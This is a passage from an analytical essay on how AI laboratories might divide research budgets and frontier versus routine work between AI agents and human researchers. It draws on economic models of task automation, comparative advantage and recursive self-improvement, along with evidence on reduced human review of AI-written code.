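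An agent's results therefore depend heavily on what other agents have already done. METR's runs on the speedrun started from a record that included some improvements by agents, so they may understate what agents could have added to a purely human recipe.

Earlier human work, by contrast, should affect how agents compare with people only if people find easy improvements faster than hard ones, which they probably do. If people found both equally fast, agents could find the same 60% of what remained, however much people had already found. METR estimates that on the speedrun, an invented change took roughly eight times as much human effort per 1% gain as one taken directly from a paper or library. If people take the easy improvements first, agents will find a smaller proportion of what remains in a heavily optimised algorithm, so a laboratory should spend less on agents there.

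METR's results also fit the model only loosely. The newer agents' gains kept growing as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a similar amount. In the model, agents' progress slows much more abruptly as they near the limit of what they can find. Real improvements probably get gradually harder for agents to find, without a sharp limit. A laboratory would still reach a point where people produced more improvement per dollar, but it would be harder to tell when.

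Nobody has measured λ for a real research problem, and Cunningham and Shetty give two different estimates of how much agents can contribute. Near the beginning of their post, they put agents' contribution to a leading algorithm, as of March 2026, at about one week of professional work. A footnote there cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated between a few days and a bit over a week for a single task. Further on, from what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, they put the contribution at around a month. METR's later test came closer to the lower figure. At 16 hours of human work per 1% gain, Claude Opus 4.8's improvement of 1.5% was equivalent to 24 hours, or three working days.

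The reach these figures imply depends on whether an agent is worth a week or a month of human work. An agent that has found everything it can is worth the amount of human work that would find the same fraction of the improvements. If people find 2% of what remains in a month, an agent worth a month of work has a reach of 2%, and an agent worth a week has a reach of about 0.5%. A reach of 0.6 would mean that people could find 60% of the improvements in that week or month. The worked example therefore fits a small problem where people could find most of the improvements quickly. On a problem that would take a team years, agents with the same abilities would get a much smaller share of the budget.

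### When discoveries extend the next agent's reach

Cunningham and Shetty also apply the model to AI R&D, where improving today's algorithms makes the next agent more capable. Each period in this version is one generation of models. For simplicity, they assume that agents find everything within their reach and do not stop at the threshold. In each generation, people find a constant fraction of what is left above it.

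Let F(λ) be the quantity of improvements up to height λ, and let h be the share of those above the agents' reach that people have already found. The total found so far is:

a = F(λ) + h[F(1) − F(λ)]

The next generation of agents has a reach of β(a − ā), where a is total discoveries, ā is the total needed before anyone can build a useful agent, and β is how much each additional discovery extends that reach. Until a passes ā, the reach is zero and people work alone, with diminishing returns. Once the reach passes 1, agents can find improvements that no person could, and total discoveries depend only on the agents.

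Suppose the agents' reach increases by a small amount. They find f(λ) times that amount in new improvements, where f(λ) is the density of improvements at the height they have just reached. Those discoveries increase the next generation's reach by β times as much again. Each generation therefore gains more reach than the last if

f(λ)β > 1.

If f(λ)β is 1.5 and the latest gain in reach was 0.04, the next two gains will be 0.06 and 0.09. If the agents then come to a part of the tree where improvements are sparser and f(λ)β is 0.5, the following gains will be 0.045 and about 0.023. Progress is self-sustaining only while there are enough improvements just above the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty also express this condition in terms of the time horizon, where each doubling must improve agents' research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

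Their condition assumes that h stays fixed, but it is exact only when h is zero. If people have already found half of the improvements just above the agents' reach (h = 0.5), extending that reach yields only half as many new ones. The full condition is (1 − h)f(λ)β > 1, so when f(λ)β is 1.5, the left side is 0.75 and the gains shrink. Human discoveries still raise the agents' reach directly by increasing the total, but they also leave fewer improvements for the agents to find.

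The condition also describes growth per generation, not per year. If gains grow by half each generation, they grow about fivefold in a year when a generation takes three months, but only by half when it takes a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. It also includes a measure of how much harder further improvement becomes as AI advances, which has much the same effect as a falling density of apples.

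Nobody has estimated f(λ) or β, but Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough calculation with a more general model. They find that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If engineers became four times as productive between those two models, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think the gain per point is rising. In a summary of the work, two of them list several ways an acceleration could die out, find none of the evidence overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

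### How the assumptions affect the split

Cunningham and Shetty note that the model leaves out people's ability to direct their search, limits on experiments, AI's help to human researchers, and the easy improvements that human discoveries can open up.

People in the model search the whole tree, so they spend part of their time finding improvements that agents could have found more cheaply. Real researchers can leave those to the agents. Suppose they search only the upper 40% of the tree and find improvements there 2.5 times as fast as before. The agents' share then rises from 26% to 34% of a budget of 1, and from 13% to 27% of a budget of 2. Spending on agents also no longer has a fixed limit, because people are not clearing the lower branches. Cunningham and Shetty are not sure that directed search would change their conclusions much, but in this example it roughly doubles the agents' share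 of the larger budget.

Directed search works only if researchers can predict where good ideas are. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), an unfinished draft, argues that AI could help a great deal in fields where good ideas follow a hidden pattern. If they are scattered at random, thinking harder cannot help to locate them, and progress depends on how many ideas people can test.

Testing ideas takes experiment compute, which adds to the cost of using agents. In the model, a laboratory can always buy more of it. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost. This suggests an agent rate of about 33 rather than 10, which would reduce the agents' share of a budget of 1 from 26% to 12%. But that estimate covers only inference, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. If the same were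 true here, agents would cost 10–30% as much as people, so their rate would be between about 3 and 10 and their share between 26% and 38%. Moderately expensive agents get more of the budget because each discovery costs more but is still worth buying. With a reach of 0.6, agents get none of the budget only when their rate falls below about 1.7.

A fixed supply of chips would have a different effect. If the chips available to agents could absorb only 0.1 of spending, agents would get 10% of a budget of 1, and each burst would last longer. The laboratory would then have to compare discoveries per chip hour instead of per dollar. By that measure, agents might do worse than people on new architectures but better on problems that can be scored quickly, where the best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested used less chip time than human experts. Limits on chips could matter a great deal, because experiments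 took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, according to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They describe the evidence as inconclusive on how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute.

When AI makes human researchers more productive, a smaller share of the budget goes to agents working alone. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that coding agents had probably made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. If the human rate in the example doubles from 1 to 2, the autonomous agents' share of a budget of 1 falls from 26% to 18%, while the fraction of improvements found rises from 79% to 90%. Part of the money for people would then pay for AI tools, so total spending on AI could still rise. However, AI does not always help researchers work faster, and METR cites an earlier study in which developers did worse with AI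 than without it.

Discoveries by people can also give agents more to do. Suppose 100 improvements remain and ten are within the agents' reach, which makes the laboratory indifferent between spending on agents and spending on people. A researcher then invents an optimiser that can be improved through 20 easy adjustments. Agents can now find 30 of 120 improvements, or a quarter, so the laboratory does better to spend on agents until they have found the 20 new ones.

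Competitions to train small models provide some evidence that human discoveries can create easy work for agents. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes agents that lost a record to human contestants. The team restarted the agents with the human records from the previous few weeks, and they improved on those results. One case does not establish how often this happens. If it happens regularly, the agents' share of a large budget will not keep shrinking as the budget grows, and laboratories will have reason to pay for both agents and people at the same time.

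## Does the frontier share rise as AI can do more?

The apple-picking model shows how much of a budget should go to agents, but not whether they should spend it on easy or hard work, because its agents never choose where to look. Growth-economics models of automation come closer to answering that question. They break production into tasks, let machines take over more of them, and calculate how much effort each task should get.

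### Research as a row of tasks

Tadepalli applied this approach to AI research in October 2026. He took a 2019 model of AI and economic growth by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and replaced its capital with inference compute. Older models add up all research effort into a single number. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

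The tasks of AI research can be ordered from 0 to 1, starting with the easiest. Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. People can do all the tasks, but AI can do only those up to a point α, so at α = 0.5 it can do the easier half. A laboratory has a fixed number of researchers, L, and a fixed amount of inference compute. Effective compute, X, is the amount of work this inference compute can do, measured in researcher-equivalents.

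If task i receives an amount of work r(i), research output is:

R = [∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli assumes that σ is between 0 and 1, so the tasks complement one another. For example, a good experimental design is of little use if nobody runs the experiment.

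This is why a laboratory should spread compute evenly over the automated tasks. When σ is 0.5 and two tasks are equally important, the formula becomes a harmonic mean. Ten units of compute then give an output of 5 if split evenly between the tasks, but only 1.8 if split nine to one.

More generally, the benefit of another unit of work on a task is proportional to r^(−1/σ), so it falls as the task receives more work. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, if one task has received half as much work as another, an extra unit of compute adds about three times as much benefit there. The laboratory therefore gains by moving compute to the tasks that have less, until every automated task has the same amount, X/α. People are also spread evenly over the tasks that AI cannot do, with L/(1 − α) on each.

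### From the allocation rule to a frontier share

Tadepalli does not calculate a frontier share, but it follows from his rule in one more step. Let b be the point in the row where frontier work begins. AI can do tasks up to α, and those between b and α are frontier tasks. Since every automated task gets the same compute, the frontier share is (α − b)/α, or 1 − b/α. It is zero while α is below b.

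Suppose the frontier is fixed as the hardest 30% of tasks, so b is 0.7, and the laboratory has one unit of human labour and nine of effective compute. The model also gives the amount of human work on each task, so the AI share of frontier work can be calculated too.

| Tasks AI can do (α) | Frontier share | AI share of frontier work | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 53% | 9.2 |
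| 0.9 | 22% | 67% | 10 |

Under this fixed definition, the frontier share rises as AI becomes able to do more. But if agents were spread evenly across tasks, it would reach only about 30%, the frontier's share of all tasks, even with α close to 1. The laboratory never concentrates its agents on the frontier, because a shortage of routine work would then delay the frontier work.

The AI share of frontier work rises much faster. At α = 0.8, AI can do a third of the frontier tasks but does more than half of the frontier work, because the laboratory has much more effective compute than labour.

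If the frontier instead means the hardest tenth of what AI can currently do, the frontier share is 10% at every value of α, even as AI takes on harder research.

Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. One doubling would then raise α from 0.5 to 0.8, and the frontier share on the fixed definition from zero to 12.5%. This calculation assumes that the longest tasks are the frontier ones, although long tasks are often routine.

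The allocation rule also changes once α passes X/(L + X), which is 0.9 in this example. Beyond that point, the laboratory has so many automated tasks that each gets less from compute than it could from people, so some people return to tasks that AI can do. At α = 0.95, half of the human effort goes to such tasks, but the model does not determine which ones. The frontier share stays at 22% if people choose frontier tasks and rises to 28% if they choose routine ones. At high levels of automation, the frontier share therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers prefer to do themselves.

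### When AI is worse at the harder tasks

The even spread assumes that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do, which is doubtful. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, for example, Claude Opus 5.0 used experiment compute about half as efficiently.

Without this assumption, the best amount of compute for a task is proportional to e^(σ−1), where e is AI's efficiency at that task. Since σ − 1 is negative, tasks at which AI is less efficient get more compute. Suppose α is 0.8 and AI is half as efficient at frontier tasks as at routine ones. Each frontier task then gets 1.31 times as much compute as a routine task, and the frontier share rises from 12.5% to about 16%. The laboratory cannot do without the frontier tasks, so it gives them the extra compute they need.

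This holds only while people's time is better spent on other work. In this example, the frontier share is highest, at about 19%, when AI is about 30% as efficient at frontier tasks as at routine ones. Below that level, researchers start to help with frontier tasks. Below about a ninth, they do all the frontier work and the share drops to zero, even though AI could do some of it. A rising share could therefore mean that AI has become good enough to be worth using on hard problems, while a later fall could mean that it needs less compute to solve them.

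If tasks could easily replace one another, with σ above one, the rule would reverse and compute would go to the tasks AI did best. With σ at 2 and AI half as efficient at the frontier, the frontier share in the example falls from 12.5% to zero. Evidence on σ is weak. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated it and borrows 0.61 from an economic model of AI automation. The nearest estimates are for substitution between research labour and the compute used in training and experiments. They range from almost no substitution to an elasticity of 2.58, depending on which compute is counted.

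### Why the remaining human tasks matter

In the table, research output more than doubles between α = 0.5 and α = 0.8, although the laboratory has no more people or compute. At α = 0.5, each automated task receives 18 units of work and each human-only task receives 2. Most of the compute adds little to output because the human-only tasks hold the research back. At α = 0.8, the one unit of labour is spread over only a fifth of the tasks, so each human-only task receives 5 units.

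Economists call this kind of drag a Baumol effect. As some tasks become cheap, the ones that do not improve come to determine the pace of the whole. In Tadepalli's model, output can never exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), however much compute the laboratory buys:

| Tasks AI can do (α) | Output with 9 units of compute | With 90 units | With unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
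| 0.8 | 9.2 | 31 | 62 |

At α = 0.5, getting AI to do harder tasks is worth far more than a tenfold increase in compute. So the laboratory has a strong reason to train agents for the work people still do, including frontier research.

That reason weakens when compute is scarce. Output also cannot exceed L + X, the total amount of work available, which is 10 with nine units of compute. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 increases output only from 9.2 to 10, and raising it further adds nothing, because the laboratory is spreading the same compute over more tasks. To gain from wider automation, it would need more chips or agents that do more with each chip.

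The output figures depend heavily on σ. If tasks could not replace one another at all, output would be 2 at α = 0.5 and 5 at α = 0.8. At σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, output would be 5.3 at α = 0.5 and 9.5 at α = 0.8. The frontier shares derived from the even spread would not change.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar bottleneck by a different route. They divide an AI system's overall efficiency, A, into the efficiencies of two parts, A₁ and A₂, and let AI help to improve only the second. If training a model requires both parts and their compute costs add up, then

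1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A 1% improvement in the second part raises overall efficiency by A₁/(A₁ + A₂) percent, which is also that part's share of the total cost. As the part improves, each further 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by less.

Suppose the architecture and the kernels each account for 50 of the 100 chip hours in a training run. If agents make the kernels ten times as efficient, the run takes 55 chip hours. Another tenfold improvement in the kernels would save only 4.5 more. Progress speeds up at first and then fades, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Even a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate by itself for a while can stop this way.

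A spurt can also end because one part is near a natural limit. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Architectures and training methods have no such obvious limit, and the efficiency of some algorithms has improved by orders of magnitude.

The same arithmetic implies that harder work becomes more valuable relative to easier work. At the start of the example, a 10% reduction in either part saves five chip hours. After the kernels have improved tenfold, a 10% reduction still saves five chip hours on the architecture but only half a chip hour on the kernels. Cunningham and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about allocation. They list the choice of which research tasks to automate as a subject for future work.

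Whether agents follow the higher return depends on how well they can do the harder work. Suppose they improve architectures a fifth as fast as kernels, in percentage terms. The laboratory should first assign them to kernels, but after the tenfold gain, architecture work saves twice as many chip hours per hour of agent time as kernel work, so the agents should switch. If they improve architectures less than a tenth as fast as kernels, they should stay with kernels and leave architectures to people. A bottleneck can therefore raise the frontier share suddenly, or leave it at zero while the value of human frontier work rises sharply.

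As in the apple-picking model, the parts that are easiest to verify are likely to improve first. Cunningham and colleagues think that agents could make solid progress on benchmarks while remaining worse at major breakthroughs. But a narrow system optimizing only for a benchmark score might come across a method with much wider uses, such as one that lets models learn from very little data.

### Choosing how far to go

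The task model starts from a fixed list of tasks. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) instead model researchers who choose their own questions, including how far to go beyond what is known. Their model describes science in general and is more about how ambitious each project is than how effort is divided among projects.

Every question in the model is a point on a line, and nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Researchers who know one answer can therefore guess the answers around it, with uncertainty that grows with distance. Society acts on a guess only if its variance is at most q, which measures how much error society can tolerate. An answer is therefore valuable both in itself and because it improves guesses about nearby questions.

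For a discovery at a distance d beyond the edge of existing knowledge, the benefit is d − d²/(6q), as long as d is no more than 4q:

| Distance beyond existing knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|
| q | 0.83q |
| 2q | 1.33q |
| 3q | 1.50q |
| 4q | 1.33q |

A longer step covers more questions but makes guesses about the questions in between less reliable. The benefit is highest for a step of length 3q, so the most novel research is not the most valuable in the short run.

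Researchers can also fill a gap between two known answers. Finding the answer at the midpoint of a gap 3q long is worth 0.75q, half as much as the best step outward. In a gap 6q long, the midpoint is worth about 1.85q, more than the best step outward. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) calculates that the two options are equally valuable when the gap is about 4.34q long, before research costs. When all the gaps are shorter than that, researchers gain more by moving outward.

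If agents fill the gaps quickly, outward steps should become relatively more attractive, much as better architectures become more valuable when kernels are easy to produce. However, filling a gap is not always routine. A result that connects two distant findings can be a discovery, and in this model it can be worth more than any single step beyond the edge.

Research also costs more when the answer is harder to guess. Researchers weigh the benefit of a question against the cost of searching for its answer, and choose how hard to search. In Gans's summary of the result, successive discoveries move outward in steps of between 2q and 3q. As research becomes cheaper, the steps approach 3q but never exceed it. If automated researchers make searching cheaper and nothing else changes, each step can therefore grow by at most 50%.

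Carnehl and Schneider call larger steps moonshots. A moonshot brings less immediate benefit than a step of 3q, but it makes the questions between it and existing knowledge easier to answer. This can justify the loss if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Researchers who care only about the immediate benefit will not attempt a moonshot even if the funder pays all their costs, so they need a reward that depends on success.

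Cheap agents alone would therefore not lead a laboratory to attempt moonshots. An agent that keeps only changes that immediately raise the score is in much the same position as a researcher who gets only the immediate benefit of their work. For moonshots to be worthwhile to the agent, its developers would have to reward results that help later research, which means waiting to see what that research finds.

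### When better AI makes research less ambitious

Gans adds an AI tool to this model. The tool gives a perfect answer to any question between two known answers if those two are no further apart than the tool's range, but it cannot answer questions beyond the edge of knowledge. The people who use the answers have the tool, and researchers choose their questions with this in mind.

Suppose research costs almost nothing. Without the tool, researchers would take steps of 3q, each worth 1.5q. A tool with a range of q doesn't change this, because a step of q is worth only q even when the tool perfectly answers every question in between. With a range of 2q, researchers shorten their steps to 2q, because each is now worth 2q. With a range of 5q, they lengthen their steps to 5q. Research therefore becomes less ambitious as the tool improves from weak to moderate, and more ambitious once it becomes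 strong.

Something similar could happen in AI R&D. A tool might predict how a training method will perform at any model size between two tested ones, as long as the larger model is no more than ten times the size of the smaller. Researchers who would have tested a model thirty times as large might then settle for ten times, because the tool could predict the results at every size in between. If the tool worked across a hundredfold range, it could encourage them to test a larger model than they otherwise would.

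The dip disappears when research is expensive enough, because researchers then take shorter steps even without the tool. The dip also depends on the assumption that AI can only fill gaps between known results. Gans bases this assumption on the view, common in 2025, that language models mainly recombine what they have learned. His model does not cover an AI that could search beyond the edge of existing knowledge by itself.

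In another version of the paper, Gans also considers AI that helps the scientists themselves. This AI reduces costs within established fields, which encourages scientists to consolidate existing knowledge. If agents lower the cost of routine research much more than that of frontier research, this effect would reduce the frontier share even as every researcher became more productive.

### Conditions for a rising, flat or falling share

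The formula 1 − b/α also covers a frontier that moves. Let b be the boundary of what the field has already established. Frontier work that succeeds becomes standard practice, so b rises over time. Starting from α = 0.8 and b = 0.7, suppose a new generation of models raises α to 0.88:

| Established methods cover (b) | Frontier share | Change from 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20% | Rises |
| 0.77 | 12.5% | Flat |
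| 0.80 | 9% | Falls |

With an even spread, the frontier share rises when α grows by a larger percentage than b, stays flat when they grow at the same rate, and falls when b grows faster. Successful research therefore tends to lower the frontier share, because if agents find many new methods and the field adopts them, b rises and the same agents now count as doing routine work. Merely reproducing known results would not raise b.

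AI's abilities improve mostly when a new model is released, while researchers establish new methods all year. The frontier share could therefore jump with each release and then drift down until the next one, even if the long-run trend were flat. Two measurements a few months apart might show a rise or a fall depending only on when the laboratory took them.

Discoveries also create routine tasks. In the starting position, AI can do 0.7 units of routine work and 0.1 units of frontier work. If a new optimiser adds 0.1 units of routine adjustments and tests that agents can do, the frontier share of AI-accessible work falls from 12.5% to about 11%, even though the agents are no less capable.

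Limits on experiments could lower the share further. Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute for their experiments. If every test of a new architecture needs a large trial run and the laboratory has no spare chips, extra agents cannot test more architectures. They can still debug code and tune small models, so the share of agents' effort spent on the frontier could fall even as α rises. The share would rise again if agents learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, or if the laboratory built more capacity for trials.

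Scarce compute could also change which discoveries laboratories look for. Many recent algorithmic improvements work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because developers were scaling up and had little reason to look for methods they could not use. If chips became the main constraint, a laboratory might focus its frontier work on methods that help small models. Those methods take less compute to test, so agents could do more of the work.

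## Where do human researchers go when routine work is automated?

Economic theory supports, up to a point, the idea that researchers who no longer have to debug code will spend their time looking for new methods. But at one software company that adopted coding agents, a clear change was that each reviewer had about twice as many code changes to check.

### Dividing the work when AI is better at everything

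People can still do useful work even if AI is better than they are at every task. Suppose an agent can complete ten routine tasks or two frontier tasks in an hour, while a researcher can complete one task of either kind. If the laboratory moves an agent to frontier work, it gives up five routine tasks for every frontier task it gains. If it moves a researcher, it gives up one. People should therefore do the frontier work, where AI is twice as fast as they are, rather than the routine work, where it is ten times as fast. Economists call this comparative advantage, and use it to explain why a country imports goods that it could make with less labour than its suppliers.

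Suppose each project needs ten routine tasks and one frontier task. With 100 researcher hours and 100 agent hours, researchers and agents can finish 100 projects if agents do the routine work and researchers do the frontier work, but only 80 if both groups divide their time in the same proportions. The table shows the best way to divide 100 researcher hours between routine and frontier work as the number of agent hours grows.

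| Agent hours | Human hours on frontier work | Frontier share | AI share of frontier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | – | 0% |
| 50 | 55 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 100 | 17% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 86% |

Up to 100 agent hours, adding agents moves people into frontier work while AI does only routine work. Beyond that, people have no routine work left to hand over, so agents have to take on some frontier tasks. The frontier share of AI work then rises towards a third, although the agents are no more capable than before. A laboratory could therefore see this share rise just because it bought more chips. If each project needed 20 routine tasks, agents would do only routine work until the laboratory had 200 agent hours.

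Comparative advantage shows where people are most useful, but not whether a laboratory should keep paying them. In the model in Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), a laboratory uses AI for a task only if AI produces more output per dollar than a person. If a researcher who costs $150 an hour completes one frontier task in that time and an agent completes two, the agent is cheaper at any price below $300 an hour. Agents could cost that much if AI labour were very scarce, but at $20 an hour the laboratory would give them both routine and frontier work.

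People are in a stronger position if AI cannot do some of the tasks at all. Jones cites estimates that imply an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.5 for the median field of science and technology. At that value, if machines do 90% of the tasks and are 100 times as cost-effective as people, people still receive 53% of the research budget under his formula, because their tasks hold back the rest.

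Expensive experiments can also keep people in frontier work. Suppose one in ten of a researcher's ideas succeeds, compared with one in twenty of an agent's, and each idea takes $300 of the researcher's time or $10 of the agent's. If testing an idea costs $1,000, each success costs an average of $13,000 with the researcher and $20,200 with the agent. If testing costs $100, the averages fall to $4,000 and $2,200. The agent's labour is thirty times cheaper in both cases, but the agent is the better choice only when experiments are cheap.

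In March 2024, five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) in which 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. Most said the main limit on progress would be the time experiments take to run. One called choosing the best experiments a crucial skill that many people already have, but thought random variation in results limits how good anyone can become at it. If so, people's advantage in choosing experiments may last only until AI reaches the same limit.

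### Questions near and far from existing knowledge

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) applies comparative advantage to questions at varying distances from existing knowledge. In the model, routine workers guess answers from existing knowledge, while "geniuses" create new knowledge to find the exact answer. A manager decides who gets each question.

There is one known answer, and *d* is a question's distance from it. A routine worker's answer is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, or nothing once *d* exceeds *q*. A genius's answer is worth 1 − η*d*², where η measures how quickly creating knowledge gets harder with distance. The same formula applies to AI geniuses, but their η is at least as high, so their answers are never worth more than a human genius's.

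With *q* at 0.25, and η at 1 for people and 2 for AI, answers at three distances have these values:

| Distance | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | Human lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before AI arrives, the manager should send scarce human geniuses to questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers can no longer help and new answers are still fairly easy to find. With unlimited AI geniuses, the manager should move them to the furthest questions, because their lead over AI is largest there.

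In this example, AI displaces routine workers in the long run because its answers are worth more than theirs at every distance above zero. More generally, under the paper's assumptions, any AI good enough to be worth using on the furthest questions will displace all the routine workers. The comparison leaves out wages, so it doesn't account for routine workers being cheap to employ.

The model also implies what share of AI's work is at the frontier, if frontier work means answering questions that existing knowledge cannot. Questions are spread evenly up to a distance of 0.5, so half of them are frontier questions. If human geniuses can handle the furthest tenth, AI handles the other 90%, and 44% of its questions are frontier ones. Agrawal and colleagues assume that routine workers keep their existing questions in the short run, so AI's frontier share starts near 100% and falls to 44% as it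 takes over routine work. Laboratories have instead handed over routine work first, probably because real AI systems were useful for coding long before they could do original research.

The division no longer holds if AI becomes better than people at creating knowledge. Suppose η is 1 for AI and 2 for people. AI's lead is then largest on the questions furthest from existing knowledge, so a laboratory with few agents should use them there and move its best people to closer questions. A laboratory with unlimited agents could use them on every question, since people do better on none. AI could concentrate on the frontier and leave easier work to people only if its lead were largest at the frontier and AI labour were still scarce.

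### One researcher and many agents

In many organisations, people attempt problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy, and it lets the most knowledgeable people avoid routine problems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms organised this way, with *workers* who attempt problems first and *solvers* who take the ones passed on.

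The better the workers are, the more of them one solver can support. Suppose answering a request for help takes a tenth as long as attempting a problem. One solver can then support 20 workers who solve half of their problems alone, 50 who solve 80%, or 200 who solve 95%. As agents improve, each researcher can therefore supervise many more of them, even if the agents still need help with the hardest problems.

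Ide and Talamàs compare two levels of AI. *Basic* AI matches the knowledge of people who were workers before it arrived. The most knowledgeable solvers switch to helping AI workers, and the best human workers become solvers for the remaining human workers. *Advanced* AI matches the knowledge of people who were solvers before it arrived. The least knowledgeable workers start asking AI for help instead of people, and some human solvers must return to routine work.

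In a laboratory, basic AI would turn some programmers into supervisors. Advanced AI could later turn some of those supervisors back into programmers, who would ask an AI system for help when they got stuck. The most knowledgeable researchers would still gain from using agents for routine work. So better AI does not have to keep moving people towards harder problems.

These results depend on computing power being so abundant that human time is the limit whenever people and AI work together. They also concern who solves difficult problems, which is different from who does frontier work. For example, an agent may ask for help because its cluster access has expired, and the researcher who restores it is doing routine work.

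### What people do now

The little evidence from laboratory staff is mostly about what they have stopped doing. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that some of the strongest engineers he has met are "now handing over almost all their coding to AI". They also cite reports that AI tools can do some of the work expected of junior researchers. Neither account covers how many hours staff now spend on frontier work.

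Better evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that tried to double each engineer's output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first used AI, and the increase grew with experience. Output per person had nearly doubled by the tenth month after the company announced its goal.

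By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and each reviewer handled twice as many as before. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also approved changes without comment more often. Developers reversed changes or fixed them after merging about as often as before, so the lighter review did not visibly reduce quality in the short term.

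The additional pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. In a laboratory, most such changes would still count as routine work because they apply known methods. The company also had no fixed research agenda for its engineers to turn to. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so He and colleagues are unsure of the exact size of the effect.

Open-source AI projects show a similar but less certain change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among contributors that the study calls fleet operators, the rate of human review fell from about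 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Reviewing agents' work can take people away from frontier work. In the earlier example of a laboratory whose agents went from 100 hours a month to 1,000, people spent 90 hours on frontier work throughout. Checking the 900 additional agent hours, at five minutes each, would take people 75 hours. If all of that came out of frontier work, only 15 of the 90 hours would remain. AI's share of frontier work would then rise to 87%, instead of 53%, because people would be doing less of it. The laboratory's total frontier hours would rise only from 100 to 115, although its agents would work ten times as much.

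A laboratory could avoid this by checking less or by using AI to review AI, as the software company did. But agents' reports of original research are harder to check than ordinary code. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers who stop working directly with a system may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot its errors, so a laboratory that moves its best people entirely into supervision could make them less able to do it.

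### More papers, fewer topics

Scientists in other fields have used AI for decades, so their publications show what people choose to study when they have help. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI methods.

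Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. By a measure of text distance similar to Tang and Yang's, papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than the others. The range was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

Data availability seems to explain much of the narrowing. AI methods work best where data is plentiful, so scientists who use them gather in those areas. A topic's popularity and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. In AI R&D, the counterpart of a data-rich area is a problem with a quick, reliable score. If researchers choose problems that suit their agents, as they do with moderately capable AI in Gans's model, routine work could increase even though people still set the agenda.

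The comparison does not prove that AI caused these differences, since more productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it. Hao and colleagues found that the advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but other differences between the scientists could still contribute to them. Their data also mostly predate large language models and exclude computer science and mathematics. A field could also narrow its range of topics without doing less frontier work, because researchers can make several major discoveries about one crowded problem.

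Individual papers may become more original when scientists use AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that AI use is positively associated with two measures of novelty and with citations. The result depended on how scientists used AI, and work that adapted it to a field's concepts was especially likely to score well on one of the novelty measures. This is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because scientists could each write more original papers while all choosing subjects from the same part of the field.

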